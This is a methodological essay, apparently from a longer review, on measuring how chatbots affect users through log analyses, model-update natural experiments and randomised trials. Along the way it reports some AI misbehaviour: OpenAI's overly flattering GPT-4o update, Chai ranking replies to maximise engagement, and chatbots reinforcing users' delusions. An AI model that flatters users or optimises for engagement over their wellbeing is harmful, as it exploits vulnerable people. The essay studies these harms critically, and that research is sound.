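
In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how much such choices matter. They used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, collecting 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false positives.

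By choosing among the models and a handful of prompt wordings, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no effect. Where human labels did show an effect, they could produce a significant result in the opposite direction 68.3% of the time. Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it this way, and the finished analysis would look no different from an honest one.

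These figures partly reflect the 5% threshold. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, this counts as an error although the two nearly agree. Error rates approached 70% for p-values close to 0.05. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may label better. However, labelling performance explained only 8% of the explainable variation in risk, and tasks on which human judges agreed closely were no less risky than others.

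None of the hypotheses involved time series, so the 31% doesn't apply directly to Granger tests. The risk could well be higher for them, since random errors in the outcome's labels can create a false Granger relation, as the hidden-mood example showed. The delusion study used one labelling model with one cutoff for delusional messages. Its chi-square is far from the threshold, so small changes in the labels are less likely to reverse the result. Even so, repeating the analysis with labels from two or three other models would take little effort and would show whether the chatbot-to-user strength stays near 1.25.

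Human labels were the best protection Baumann and colleagues found. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when human and model labels were mixed without a statistical correction. Corrections that use the human labels to adjust for the model's errors reduced false positives to the intended level, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

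Human judges have more to do for a Granger test than for a comparison of manifestos. They would have to label short runs, each containing a user's message, the reply and the user's next message, because the test compares each message with what came just before. A hundred messages picked at random from a log would be useless. The judges should also label the user's messages separately from the chatbot's. At three labels per run, each judge would give 3,000 labels for 1,000 runs, which is a few weeks' work for a small team.

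## Changes in users when the chatbot itself changes

Accurate labels would not remove the main difficulty with a usage log, which is that the replies change when the user does. In the hidden-mood example, an agitated reply was a sign of an agitated user. A model update is a natural experiment because it changes the replies for reasons unrelated to the users' state. If a company replaces the model behind its chatbot on a Tuesday, users who were calm on Monday and users who were desperate all get the new one.

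Updates can change a chatbot's replies a great deal without users noticing much. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new version of its chatbot on 27 September. With the same prompts, the average comment on a presidential action went from 31 characters to 90 and the judgements became more cautious, all in a single step. The main visible sign in the interface was a renamed option.

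Mistral moved accounts in phases, so different users got the change on different dates. An analyst who assumes one date for everyone can mistake a sudden jump for a gradual trend. If each user's score jumps by 3 points on the day of the move, and the company moves accounts evenly over 30 days, the average score rises by 0.1 points a day over that period. An analyst who knows each account's date can do better by comparing users who have moved with users who haven't on the same day. This works only if the company chose the order for reasons unrelated to how its users were doing.

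Trials before a launch also make the date of a change less clear. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) dates the change to the start of a website's trials, because using the full launch would have left a six-month gap between the "before" and "after" periods.

### A jump or a change of slope

An interrupted time series design fits one line to the outcome before the update and lets the line change afterwards:

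$$Y_t = a + b(t-t_0) + jD_t + k(t-t_0)D_t + e_t.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the average outcome on day $t$, $t_0$ is the date of the update, and $D_t$ is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The slope before the update is $b$, the jump at the update is $j$, and the change in slope is $k$. Suppose the share of emotional messages rises by 0.1 of a percentage point a day before the update, jumps by 2 points when the update arrives, and then rises by 0.3 of a point a day. Then $b$ is 0.1, $j$ is 2 and $k$ is 0.2.

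To interpret $j$ and $k$ as effects of the update, the analyst has to assume that the earlier straight-line trend would have continued without it. This assumption fails if the school year starts in the same week as the update, or if the trend was already curving before it.

A regression kink design looks only for a sudden change of slope. Economists developed it for rules such as unemployment benefits that rise with past earnings up to a cap. With dates in place of earnings, the equation is

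$$Y_t = a + b(t-t_0) + k(t-t_0)D_t + \text{curved terms} + e_t,$$

where the change in slope, $k$, is the kink. The curved terms, such as $(t-t_0)^2$, can differ on the two sides of the date, so the old trend need not be straight. The assumption is that every other influence on the outcome changes smoothly around the date.

If a new model changes its users gradually, we would expect a kink in the trend. A jump on the first day is more likely to be a direct response to different replies. For example, if the new model stops asking people how they feel, they will stop telling it the same day, even though they haven't changed.

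It is easy, though, to find a kink where there is none. If an outcome rises, levels off and falls along a smooth arc, straight lines fitted before and after any date on that arc will show a downward change of slope. Adding curved terms reduces this problem, but curved fits tend to be erratic at the edge of their data, which is where the design measures the kink.

### Dates on which nothing happened

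With either design, ordinary p-values can be far too small because successive days resemble each other. If 80% of any departure from the average carries over to the next day, the mean of 90 days is only about as precise as the mean of ten independent days. Statistical corrections for this exist, but they work poorly on short series. A more direct check is to pretend that the update happened on other dates and see how often these placebo dates produce an equally large jump. (The placebo checks described earlier replaced the outcome or the replies instead.)

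Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, show how much this can matter. They studied the visitors that ChatGPT sends to their company's website. In January 2026 the company rewrote many of its pages to attract more of these visitors, and by May visits from ChatGPT to the rewritten part of the site had grown 6.1-fold. But visits from ChatGPT to the rest of the site had also grown, by a factor of 3.5, because ChatGPT was sending more people to websites.

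To remove that general growth, Watanabe and Nakayashiki analysed the ratio between the two groups of pages, with 26 weeks of data before the change and 21 after. The interrupted time series showed a jump by a factor of 1.82, with a p-value of .001 after a standard correction for similarity between successive weeks. As a placebo test, they then estimated a jump at each candidate date within the earlier 26 weeks. The largest placebo jump was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.60 for the real one. This comparison gave a p-value of .16, and they call the effect suggestive.

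A p-value of .16 isn't evidence that the rewriting did nothing. A short series has few placebo dates. With 18 of them, the p-value can't fall below 1/19, or about .05, even if the real jump is bigger than every placebo jump. Each placebo jump is also noisier than the real one because it relies on fewer weeks of data. Researchers who study chatbot users therefore need a long record from before the update. They also need an equivalent of the untouched pages, such as users of a chatbot that didn't change.

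### Three model switches on WildChat

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used a kink design on a version of WildChat with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They suspect that chatbots learn common opinions from people and repeat them back, and that people mistake the repetition for independent confirmation, which would make users' ideas more alike. They predicted that the diversity of ideas in users' messages would turn downward whenever a new model version, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one.

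To measure diversity, they had a language model extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and software arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters near the root. Now take two concepts at random from a set of messages and find the smallest cluster that contains both. If the whole tree has $N$ concepts and that cluster has $S$, the diversity of the set is

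$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathrm{E}[N/S]}{\log N},$$

where E is the average over all such pairs. In a tree of a million concepts, two unrelated concepts share only the root, so $S$ is a million. If all pairs are like that, $D$ is 1. If every pair shares a cluster of 1,000 concepts, $D$ is 0.5, and if all the concepts are identical, $D$ is 0.

The measure is very sensitive to repetition, because a pair of identical concepts has an enormous $N/S$. If 99% of pairs are unrelated and 1% are identical, the average ratio is about 10,000 and $D$ falls from 1 to 0.33. A few people who repeatedly send the same request could therefore make the whole site look less diverse. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations, most of them probably from automated use, whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others, but smaller batches of repeated requests would have stayed in. Their main analysis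 used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Three switches could be tested, two between versions of GPT-3.5 and one between versions of GPT-4. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three, each time with a p-value below .05. The evidence is weakest for the later GPT-3.5 switch, where only two of six diversity measures showed a significant downturn and one turned upward (p = .06). Over the whole year, the main measure of diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

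These daily figures combine everyone who used the site, so the arrival of users with narrower interests could produce a downturn even if no user changed. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran a second set of regressions on the most active 1% of users, with a separate baseline for each user and controls including the date, language and conversation length. These regressions estimate how much a user's diversity changes with each version switch. To make the six measures comparable, the table shows each estimate divided by the standard deviation of its regression's residuals.

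| Measure of diversity | Users | Change per switch | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree measure, all concepts | 197 | −0.04 | .50 |
| Tree measure, without automated messages | 272 | −0.04 | .35 |
| Tree measure, moral, political and religious concepts (main measure) | 181 | −0.12 | .07 |
| Height in the tree of the shared cluster | 272 | −0.001 | .98 |
| Evenness of spread over topics | 227 | −0.14 | .035 |
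| Difference in topics between conversations | 227 | −0.14 | .030 |

All six estimates are negative, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The measures draw on overlapping messages from overlapping groups of users, so a chance dip in one will tend to appear in the others. Two estimates are significant at the 5% level, but neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction for six tests, and neither uses the main measure.

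The number of switches rises with the date, and the regressions control for the date only as a straight line. If diversity fell along a curve, the estimated effect of switches would include some of that curvature. The regressions test for a lasting drop in the level of diversity after each switch, whereas the kink design tests for a change in its slope, so the regressions are not quite a check on the kink design's result.

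Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and warn that other causes coinciding with a switch can make a kink design's results misleading. They argue that rival companies' releases didn't fall on the switch dates. But they write that they aren't yet certain why the drops occur, and even a well-established drop would not prove their explanation. If a new version refused more political questions, for example, people would raise fewer political ideas with it even if their opinions had not converged. Adding placebo dates would be useful, since a year of WildChat contains hundreds of days without a switch.

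### A companion forum after the release of GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, with little warning, replaced GPT-4o, a model that many people with AI companions loved for its humour and spontaneity. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied the reaction on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 75,000 members. The researchers collected 41,867 posts and comments and scored them with a word list that rates each word's pleasantness from 0 to 1.

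Pleasantness changed little on the day of the release, but it went from rising by 0.00017 a day to falling by 0.00033 a day. After 100 days, this would put it 0.05 below the old trend. The score for how much control the words convey also went from rising to falling.

The scores can fall just because members start posting about different subjects. Threads about model changes and restrictions used less pleasant words than other threads, by 0.88 standard deviations. These threads became more common after the release, while posts sharing pictures and creative prompts became rarer. Someone who posts a portrait of a companion in July and a complaint about GPT-5 in September lowers the average, whether or not that person feels any worse. Members also complained about refusals and about ChatGPT rerouting their messages to stricter models. If the refusals and rerouting began some weeks after GPT-5,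 they would add to a gradual decline that the regression attributes to the release.

The sampling method could also produce a decline. Reddit returns at most 1,000 posts per query, so between October and December 2025 Lee and colleagues collected the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, then added other posts by those users. The newest posts therefore probably date from after the release, and the earlier months rely more on popular posts. If popular posts are more cheerful than ordinary ones, the average would fall over the year even if the forum's mood never changed.

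Forum data also cover only people who post. A member who is content with GPT-5 may not post, and one who has given up on AI companions may leave. Some members told Lee and colleagues that they preferred private groups, where strangers were less likely to harass them. So the posts are good evidence that the update upset people who were attached to GPT-4o, but they can't show whether the average member's wellbeing fell.

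In a survey of 43 people with AI companions and interviews with 13, several described the update as something like a loss, while one found GPT-5 "not overblown which is far better". Many moved their companions to other chatbots, such as Claude or Grok, by copying over instructions and records of past conversations. These users were no longer using the model whose effect the regression is supposed to measure.

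App reviews have similar limits. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) matched 210,840 reviews of Character AI to the version of the app available at the time. The average rating typically moved by about 0.3 of a star from one version to the next, so a drop of that size after any one update is not unusual. The study didn't follow individual reviewers, and most complaints were about things like technical faults, content filters and advertising. A better study of wellbeing would survey the same people before and after an update, including some whose chatbot didn't change.

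### Do users' habits change at all?

Two large studies of logs suggest that many habits form early and persist. Hicke and Tomlinson found that most of the change among Bing Copilot users came from newcomers. They also found that heavy users wrote more complex messages than light users from the start, so the heavy users hadn't learned to do so through practice. Between the first and last quarters of users' active days, the number of different tasks and subjects they brought to the chatbot fell by roughly 10–30%. These are averages, so they would hide changes that went in opposite directions for different people.

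Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined the first message of each conversation for 7,955 WildChat users, separating what people asked for from how they phrased it. The most regular users made a new kind of request in about two of every three conversations, but settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five conversations. Those who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

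Zhu and colleagues think that early messages shape later ones. But a generally polite person would produce the same pattern, and their regression can't fully separate the two explanations because each user has only one set of early messages. They acknowledge that they can't determine cause from their data.

They also found that a new model may weaken these habits. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became about as varied as a beginner's. But these users chose when to move, and some may have moved because they had a new kind of task. The version switches that Qiu and colleagues studied are better evidence in this respect, because the site switched everyone at once.

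The 300 donated ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected seem to show much larger changes. Users followed at least one of the chatbot's suggestions in about 11% of conversations before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and in almost 50% by the end of the period.

This is compatible with stable habits, because people can follow suggestions only when the chatbot makes them. Over the whole period, users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns (a turn is a message and its reply) and passed one up in 24.6%. The other 57.1% had no suggestion. Users therefore accepted about 43% of the suggestions they got. Suppose that this rate never changed, and that a typical conversation has five replies to which the user responds. Users will then follow at least one suggestion in about 10% of conversations if 5% of replies contain one, and in about 50% of conversations if 30% of replies do.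 More frequent suggestions could thus explain the entire rise, even if users were no more willing to follow them than before. The published averages don't show whether that willingness changed.

Another of their results suggests that the chatbot changed more than its users did. The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to around 60%. Over the same period, the share of users' messages that addressed it like a person stayed between 20% and 30%.

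The average share of a user's turns that treated ChatGPT as a companion grew from 5.7% in May 2024 to 9.1% by mid-2025. More chatting alone wouldn't explain this growth, since the figure is a share of each person's turns. But GPT-4o also made spoken conversation more natural, and the donors treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of voice turns, compared with 14% of other turns. So the growth may reflect a shift towards voice more than a growing attachment to the chatbot.

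The studies also measured different behaviour at different times. Zhu and colleagues looked only at opening messages, which people write before the chatbot has suggested anything, and their data end in the month GPT-4o came out. The Copilot data end four months later, and Karnam and colleagues analysed conversations up to October 2025. People may well keep their own ways of asking for things while accepting whatever a new model offers.

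A later update that removed the suggestions would help to show whether the users had changed, without taking the chatbot away from anyone. If people went back to behaving as they did before GPT-4o, the change was probably in the chatbot. If they began asking "what should I do next?" more often than they had in 2023, they would have acquired a habit that continued after the suggestions stopped. ChatGPT's exports record which model wrote each message, so an analyst could align the donors' logs by the date each donor's chatbot changed.

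## What randomised experiments can and cannot replace

A model update reaches most of a chatbot's users within weeks, so researchers can mistake the effects of anything else that happens in those weeks for effects of the update. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign which chatbot each person gets, or whether they can use one at all. Bad moods, divorces and sleepless weeks are then about equally common in every group, whether or not the logs record them.

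Randomised experiments can test whether something is harmful without exposing more people to it, although researchers who run Granger tests on logs instead, including Mehta and colleagues, usually argue that an experiment would be unethical. To study smoking, for example, doctors randomly chose which smokers would get help with quitting, and years later compared their health with that of the other smokers.

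### Which experiments are off limits?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran experiments that took a chatbot away for a while, compared versions that differed in warmth or flattery, or had a second language model play the user. Researchers can't ethically run experiments that induce delusions or severe dependence on purpose.

A trial comparing chatbot versions is easiest to defend ethically when the versions resemble what people already use. If a company has given everyone a flattering chatbot, assigning half of a group of volunteers to a plainer one exposes nobody to more flattery than usual. Even so, a trial of warm chatbots may make some people attached to them. Taking a chatbot away can also hurt people, as the reaction to the loss of GPT-4o showed, and it could be dangerous for someone who relies on it when they feel suicidal. Researchers manage these risks through informed consent, monitoring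 and exclusions, but excluding people limits what they can learn.

Companies have fewer scruples about randomising. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes such tests on the companion app Chai, with groups of 10,000 new users. The company scored candidate replies by how likely they were to keep a user talking and sent the ones that scored well. This made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the number of returning users by more than 30%.

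*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes small A/B tests as a normal step before a model's release. OpenAI ran one on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it to everyone, then began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people too much.

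A company has already randomly assigned people to a more flattering chatbot or a less flattering one. That doesn't make the practice ethical, since users of a commercial product rarely agree to a specific experiment. But it changes what the premise can justify, because the assignment took place anyway and lacked only a measure of how the users were doing. A company that records only ratings and return visits exposes people to the same risk as one that also surveys their loneliness, and it learns less. For harms that appear within weeks, outsiders rely on logs partly because they can't see the results of such tests or can't add a questionnaire to them.

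### A controlled dose of warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which preceded *PRISM-X*, reports the largest of the trials discussed here. The researchers trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a language model's internal activity in a chosen direction, to make Meta's Llama-3.1-70B seek a relationship with the user. The dose is the number by which the vector is multiplied. At +1 the model joked, claimed feelings and showed personal interest in the user, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as Meta had released it. On this scale, the median model released in 2025 would score about 0.28.

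Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses, and the participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares participants on the warm doses with those on the cold ones. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations with 95% confidence intervals.

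| Outcome | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

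The first five differences are effects of the chatbot's manner. Users' unmeasured moods cannot explain them, because the dose was assigned at random and stayed the same however the user behaved.

The null results in the last two rows are informative because they rule out an average difference in emotional health of more than about 0.05 standard deviations between warm and cold chatbots over a month. That is a much tighter bound than most of the panel surveys could give. They compare two kinds of chatbot, though, so they don't show that using either is harmless. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is surprising if you expect emotional conversations to help. Participants did feel a little better straight after talking to the warm versions, much as people who talked in Heffner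 and colleagues' study felt better than those who wrote, but this had not led to better emotional health after a month.

The effects varied with time and dose in ways that would not be visible in a short log. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5, so a straight-line regression of attachment on warmth, the standard form of a Granger test, would understate the effect of moderate warmth and overstate that of extreme warmth.

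Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependence. About 23% of participants fitted this profile. The warm versions added roughly one such person for every 23 who used them (one-sided p = .025). This is weaker evidence than the table because four weekly ratings give a noisy trend, so chance alone will put some people in the profile. People could also fit the profile without any harm to their work or sleep.

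### Flattery, companionship and a fellow student

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems every other day with one of three chatbots, which either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest had no assigned chatbot. At the end, people with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. People with the agreeable chatbot were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family.

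People with the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others and felt about as well understood by them as people with the neutral one, and they were no less humble about their own opinions. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so that result needs to be replicated. A usage log would almost certainly miss a change in social satisfaction, because someone who enjoys dinner with friends slightly less may never mention it to a chatbot.

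*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a smaller trial, in which 183 people were assigned to ten minutes a day of either the companion chatbot Replika or word games. After 21 days, the trial found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. A simple comparison of final scores in a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, though adjusting for starting scores would lower that figure. The trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

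Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, compared two weeks of texting a chatbot named Sam with two weeks of texting another first-year student or keeping a journal. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, the assignment was random and the journal entry was one sentence each evening. Sam was built to be consistently supportive, but talking to it did not bring the benefits that texting a randomly chosen student did. The choice of comparison therefore matters, because a chatbot can look harmless next to word games or a diary and still be a worse use of an evening than talking to another person.

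Randomisation protects against hidden common causes when researchers test whether the assigned chatbot had an effect, but not when they analyse how it had that effect. Guingrich and Graziano found that participants who thought of Replika as more humanlike also reported a larger impact on their relationships, but participants were not randomly assigned to think of it that way. Ibrahim and colleagues attributed 41% of the drop in social satisfaction to a narrower gap between how well people felt understood by the chatbot and by the humans they knew. But someone whose friendship soured in the second week for reasons unrelated to the chatbot would also feel less understood by humans and less satisfied.

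### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues took the chatbot away from 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical help. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Blocking access in both groups made their experience of the study more alike, which should have reduced differences that came merely from taking part.

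Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. People in that group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The effects on emotional state and general wellbeing were not significant.

In the follow-up survey two weeks later, the estimated improvement was 0.08 standard deviations for emotional state and 0.07 for wellbeing, with confidence intervals that reach about 0.2. These null results are compatible with no change in either measure and with a change as large as the one in loneliness, so they don't establish that wellbeing stayed the same while loneliness fell.

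The loneliness result is fairly fragile. Zhao and colleagues had planned for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. The p-value was .028, and loneliness was one of two outcomes with a specific preregistered prediction, so a Bonferroni correction would give .056. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). For the extra dropouts to produce the whole difference at the final survey, they would have had to end up about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than the people who stayed. That would be a large gap, and weighting the data for dropout gave similar results, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

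A mismatch between reported and recorded use at follow-up is more worrying. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. But in the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Participants may have cut back on other assistants, or those who shared their records may have been unusual. Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. If so, they could have done the same when asked about loneliness, since they all knew how long they had abstained. A trial that compares two versions of a chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues' did, is less exposed to this problem because participants don't know what the other version is like.

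Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure the effect of stopping on established users, which isn't the reverse of the effect of starting. Someone who let friendships lapse during two years of heavy use won't get them back in a fortnight, and a ban may cause relief or boredom even if ordinary use never caused the opposite.

### Heavy use by choice

The randomised half of Phang and colleagues' study shows directly how assigned and chosen behaviour can lead to different conclusions about the same people. The 981 people who completed the four weeks were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. They were also randomly assigned to have personal conversations, practical ones or conversations about anything they liked. They chose how many minutes to spend beyond a small daily minimum.

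The assigned conditions had modest, mixed effects. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence, compared with open-ended ones. The time participants chose to spend with the chatbot was related to outcomes much more consistently. Across conditions, people who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less.

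The second pattern doesn't show that long conversations with a chatbot make people lonely, because the trial didn't assign how long each person talked. As in the panel surveys, lonelier people may have talked more. An analyst with only the logs would see the same pattern and might conclude that the conversations caused the loneliness.

The small effects of the assigned conditions also do not show that heavy use is harmless. The conditions varied the kind of chatbot, while the association is with the amount of use, so comparing the two does not give an estimate of the bias in the association. The comparison does show that a strong and consistent association with chosen behaviour can exist even when the randomised conditions have weak effects. Estimating how much of the association is causal would require randomising how long people use the chatbot.

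Combining a randomised variable with one that users choose is also risky. A claim such as "voice loses its advantage among heavy users" compares groups that are no longer randomised, because people choose how much they use the chatbot and the assigned condition can influence that choice. Suppose text suits anyone, while long voice conversations suit mainly people who live alone. Half of the heavy text users live alone and have a loneliness score of 7, and the other half score 4, for an average of 5.5. All the heavy voice users live alone and average 7. Voice then looks 1.5 points worse than text among heavy users, even though it had no effect on anyone's loneliness.

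In an encouragement design, researchers randomly assign half of the users to get a daily reminder to use the chatbot (or, more safely, to take a break from it), without forcing anyone to comply. Suppose a reminder to use it adds five minutes a day and loneliness rises by 0.02 standard deviations. If the reminder affects loneliness only through the extra minutes, each daily minute adds 0.004 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise from final loneliness scores alone, the trial would need about 78,000 people. That is far beyond a university's budget, but it is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

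Zhao and colleagues' trial offers a weaker test of the same idea. If daily use caused loneliness in proportion to the time spent, people who gave up two hours a day should have benefited more than people who gave up twenty minutes. But the benefit was unrelated to how long people had been using AI each day (p = .97), although it was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Participants estimated their own minutes, which makes the comparison less precise. Still, the result is some evidence against treating the association with heavy use as a simple effect of time spent.

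### One rewritten reply

All of these trials change weeks of replies at once, whereas an audit called SIM-VAIL changed a single reply. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play users with symptoms of psychosis, mania, depression and other conditions. The simulated users held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

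In each conversation that turned bad, the researchers found the first reply that scored at least 7 and split the conversation there. One branch kept the reply, and the other replaced it with a calmer version. The simulated user and the chatbot then continued in both branches. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored 0.41 points lower in the branch with the calmer reply. Earlier mood or topic can't explain the difference, because both branches were identical up to the split.

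This is close to the experiment suggested earlier for Mehta and colleagues' flywheel, in which a chatbot that has begun to endorse a delusion tends to go on doing so. The results support the general idea that one bad reply makes later ones worse. They are weaker evidence of how long this lasts. The researchers found no significant fading over five turns, but the confidence interval runs from no fading to about 0.35 of a point, which would be most of the effect.

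A second intervention rewrote the user's message just before the bad reply and had the chatbot answer again. This affected the reply far more reliably than the bad reply affected the next one. If both tests used all 482 pairs of branches, the effect was about four times as large relative to its variation between pairs. Over a single step, users' messages influenced the chatbots' replies more than the chatbots' own previous replies did, which agrees with the large user-to-chatbot effect in the delusion logs.

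The judging model read the whole preceding conversation, including the reply that the researchers had rewritten, so it may have scored later replies more leniently when they followed a calm one. Having people score the later replies without seeing the rewritten reply would check this. In a separate test, the scores of 27 clinicians correlated slightly better with the model's scores (.49) than with each other's (.41). This is reassuring about the model, but the limited agreement among clinicians suggests that a concerning reply may be hard to define clearly.

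The larger gap is that the audit measures the chatbot's behaviour, not any person's beliefs or sleep. The simulated user's script told it to stay in character and try to draw out a harmful answer, so it would keep pushing in either branch. A real person who got the calmer reply might have felt relieved and gone to bed, or felt insulted and opened a different chatbot. The clinicians judged most of the simulated exchanges plausible, but a simulated user can write realistic messages and still not react to a changed reply as a real user would. *PRISM-X* gives a reason to doubt that simulated users can stand in for real ones, because real users' flattery predicted more flattery from the chatbot while simulated users' flattery predicted less.

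Simulated users are well suited to studying what a chatbot will do, and researchers can use them to try replies that would be dangerous to send to a patient. But these tests don't establish whether the patient would have been better off.

### How far analyses of logs miss

The best way to learn how much to trust an analysis of logs is to check it against an experiment that measured the same effect. No one appears to have done this for a Granger test on chatbot conversations. Researchers at Facebook have done it twice for other kinds of influence, with very different results.

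Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, used 15 advertising experiments with 500 million observations. Each experiment randomly selected which users could see a company's adverts. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared users who saw the adverts with similar users who didn't, adjusting for many personal characteristics and past activities, as an analyst with only logs would have to. In half of the experiments, every method of adjustment misestimated the increase in purchases by a factor of about three. An advert that raised purchases by 20% might have seemed to raise them by 60%. Most of the errors were overestimates, but some were underestimates, so dividing every estimate by three wouldn't correct them.

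In *Bias and High-Dimensional Adjustment in Observational Studies of Peer Effects* (2021), Eckles and Bakshy asked how much more likely people are to share a link if a friend has shared it. An experiment that randomly hid some friends' links measured the true effect. A simple non-experimental comparison overstated it by more than 300%, and adjusting for age, sex and similar facts barely helped. Adjusting for how often people had previously shared links from the same sources removed 91% of the error. Adjusting for more than 3,700 measures of past behaviour removed over 97%, leaving an estimate about 10% too high and statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's.

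That result is encouraging for Granger tests, because the most useful adjustment was for a person's own past behaviour of the same kind, which a Granger test always includes. But two features of link sharing made the task easier. Facebook records without error whether someone shared a link, whereas labels for delusional thinking are often wrong, and error in the outcome lets a chatbot with no influence pass the test. Most people have also shared links many times. A first delusion is both new and rare, and Eckles and Bakshy warn that their success may not extend to new or rare behaviours.

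Advertising is probably the closer analogy. Facebook's system shows adverts to people whose recent activity suggests that they are about to buy, and a chatbot writes its replies in response to what the user has just revealed. In both cases, the supposed cause depends partly on information that already predicts the outcome. Until somebody has compared log-based estimates with experimental ones for chatbots, analysts should allow for the possibility that an effect estimated from logs may be three times too large or entirely false.

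A company could check its log analyses against its A/B tests at little cost. For each test of a warmer model, it could use logs from before the test to estimate how warm replies relate to later loneliness, predict the difference in loneliness between the two groups from that estimate, and compare the prediction with the test's result. After twenty or thirty such tests, analysts would know roughly how often a positive result from logs is false. A Bayesian interpretation of a Granger test requires this rate, which cannot be estimated from logs alone.

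### What a month with volunteers leaves out

Severe harm is too rare for the trials so far to detect reliably. Even if none of Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants had developed a delusion, the data would be compatible with a rate as high as one in 680 over the four weeks. A trial would need to follow nearly half a million people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that one version of a chatbot doubled the risk from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

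Averages can also hide harm to a few users. If the warm chatbots had lowered the emotional health of 1% of their users by one standard deviation and had not affected the rest, the average would have fallen by 0.01 standard deviations, which is well inside the confidence interval around zero.

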